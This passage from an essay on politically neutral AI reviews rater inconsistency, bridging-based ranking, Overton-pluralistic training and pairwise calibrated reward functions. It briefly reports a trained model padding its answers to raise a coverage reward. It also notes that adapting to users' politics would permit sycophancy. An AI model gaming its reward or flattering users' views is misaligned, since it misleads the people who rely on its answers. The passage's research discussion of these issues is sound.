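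The researchers looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of AI answers scored from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. Balanced political answers can be read in the same two ways.

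Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency would not cancel out in a large panel. But removing inconsistent raters could also remove a more permissive view, and they have not shown that doing so produces a better reward model. Raters' ideology and other traits did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing raters from particular groups.

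If some raters on a politically divided panel would randomly change their stated positions a month later, a developer who sorts raters by those positions will put some of them on the wrong side and measure too small a gap between the sides. The developer could estimate the size of this error by repeating a few items later in the task. Repeating items would not detect people who consistently interpret a word such as "fair" differently from other raters.

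### Can an AI be politically neutral?

Supporters of bridging often present it as neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality cannot exist, because a moderate answer is itself a political position and refusing to take a position tends to favour the stronger side. Training data and raters also introduce biases that nobody knows how to remove completely.

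They think neutrality is still worth approximating, and they describe eight ways to do it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across a system, a developer can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's politics, or publish the system's leanings. Society can also encourage many AI systems with different leanings.

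Each kind of neutrality has drawbacks. For example, refusing to answer frustrates users, and a list of every view can be too long to read. Adapting to each user's politics, which Fisher and colleagues call "reflective neutrality", would permit political sycophancy, so a developer who wants to reduce sycophancy would have to reject it.

The case for bridging starts from the view that neutrality should build trust between opposing groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, quotes a description of bridging-based ranking as aiming to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". Stray and colleagues borrow the idea that a neutral party needs the trust of both sides from conflict mediation. They would prefer one AI source that everyone trusts to several that rival groups trust separately. *Community by Design*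 (2025) proposes something similar for news, which would center on shared facts and values and clearly separate them from divisive opinion.

PARETO offers some support for this argument, because people who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the model and would use it again. But each person rated only a few answers, so the study can't show whether trust would last or whether a shared source would make people less hostile to each other.

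### Objections to bridging

One objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that requiring approval from both sides helps minorities, because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive others away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker.

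The first reply works only when the smaller side is the less powerful one. If a few large employers oppose a rule that most workers want, counting both sides' approval equally gives the employers extra weight. The second reply works only if keeping everyone on the same source matters more than correcting an imbalance of power, which the critics dispute.

Another objection is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes as presenting opposing views as equally credible when clear evidence or consensus supports one of them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists false balance as a biased technique because it gives fringe views undue legitimacy. PARETO's participants rarely disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they complained of false balance more often than they did about the models' default answers.

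Stray and colleagues reply that a view with enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that a group shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They accept exceptions, such as incitement to violence. Their argument is a reasonable defence of including a widespread moral view. On the crime question, however, widespread belief that crime rose is a poor reason to present the claim as a serious possibility. A model could acknowledge that many people believe it and still say that it is false.

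A bridging score can also overlook people who belong to neither camp. In the Community Notes data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that active raters form two clusters along the left–right axis but spread out continuously along a second axis, which may reflect trust in institutions. Dividing raters into two sides on the second axis as well would therefore misdescribe many of them.

Stray and colleagues suggest a method for choosing which positions to include when a question has more than two. If a developer allows k positions, any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population is entitled to representation. A group with 20% of the population is therefore guaranteed a place only if the developer allows at least five positions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that the usual bridging methods typically lack theoretical guarantees,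 even though they have worked well in practice.

### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of views that society currently regards as acceptable, known as the Overton window, instead of seeking one position that both sides approve of. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to answer this way, listing several perspectives and then summarising them.

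The reward depends mainly on coverage, the share of views on a reference list that the answer includes. If the list has five views and the answer matches three, coverage is 0.6. Each perspective in the answer can match only one view on the list, so one broad statement can't count several times. A smaller part of the reward is for perspectives that differ from each other. Without that part, the model padded its answers to increase coverage.

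The training worked well on the researchers' own test, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 21.0 to 47.2. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives. On a separate set of political questions, the trained model scored 0.363, compared with 0.265 for the untrained model even when it was told to give several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 0.376.

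Under this approach, partisan raters could say which views belong on the list and whether an answer states their own view fairly, but they would not vote on which view should win. A panel split 90 to 10 would produce the same reward as one split 60 to 40, provided both views were on the list. Raters would still have to accept answers that include their opponents' views, and some of PARETO's participants did not.

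The main difficulty is deciding what goes on the list. Fu, Son and Bogunovic used perspectives generated by a language model and reviewed by people, and they warn that these may favour majority groups. A list can also include a widespread falsehood. If "crime rose" were on the list for the crime question, the reward would encourage false balance. Stray and colleagues also point out that adding a perspective always raises a coverage score, even if it makes the answer harder to read or lowers one group's approval.

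### Several reward functions

Pairwise calibration keeps the disagreement between raters in the reward itself. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it.

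A single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the three votes of the panel that split 60 to 40 on the police budget. Two reward functions can reproduce them exactly if one, with a weight of 0.6, ranks the answers left, balanced, right, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks them in reverse.

The researchers train the reward functions one at a time, fitting each new one to the remaining errors. They tested the method on four preference datasets, none of them specifically about politics. Sets of two to four reward functions matched the raters' splits better than any single reward function that always picks the same winner could.

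Developers don't need to know the raters' parties, but this also means the method can't recover who the groups are. Suppose every vote between two of the three answers splits 50 to 50. Nobody likes the balanced answer best if half the raters rank them left, balanced, right, and the other half the reverse. But the votes would look the same if half the panel liked the balanced answer best and ranked them balanced, left, right, while the other half ranked them in reverse.

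The method could also drop small minorities. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. If the cutoff were twice the lowest possible rate of disagreement, the 40% group's reward function would stay, because it disagrees with 60% of raters, which is less than twice the majority's 40%. A 5% minority that opposed everyone else on every pair would lose its reward function.

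The developer must then decide how to use the language models trained on the different reward functions. If the system picks one at random according to the weights, the 60–40 panel would lead to mostly left-wing answers about 60% of the time and mostly right-wing ones about 40%. The balanced answer would seldom appear because neither reward function ranks it first. If users choose the model that suits them, each side hears its own arguments. The developer could also show several answers together or merge them into one, but would then have to decide again what a fair combination looks like.

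Calibration also reproduces raters' mistakes. If 35% of raters preferred the false answer about crime to the correct one, reward functions with 35% of the weight would also score the false answer higher. Halpern and colleagues caution that the method may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.
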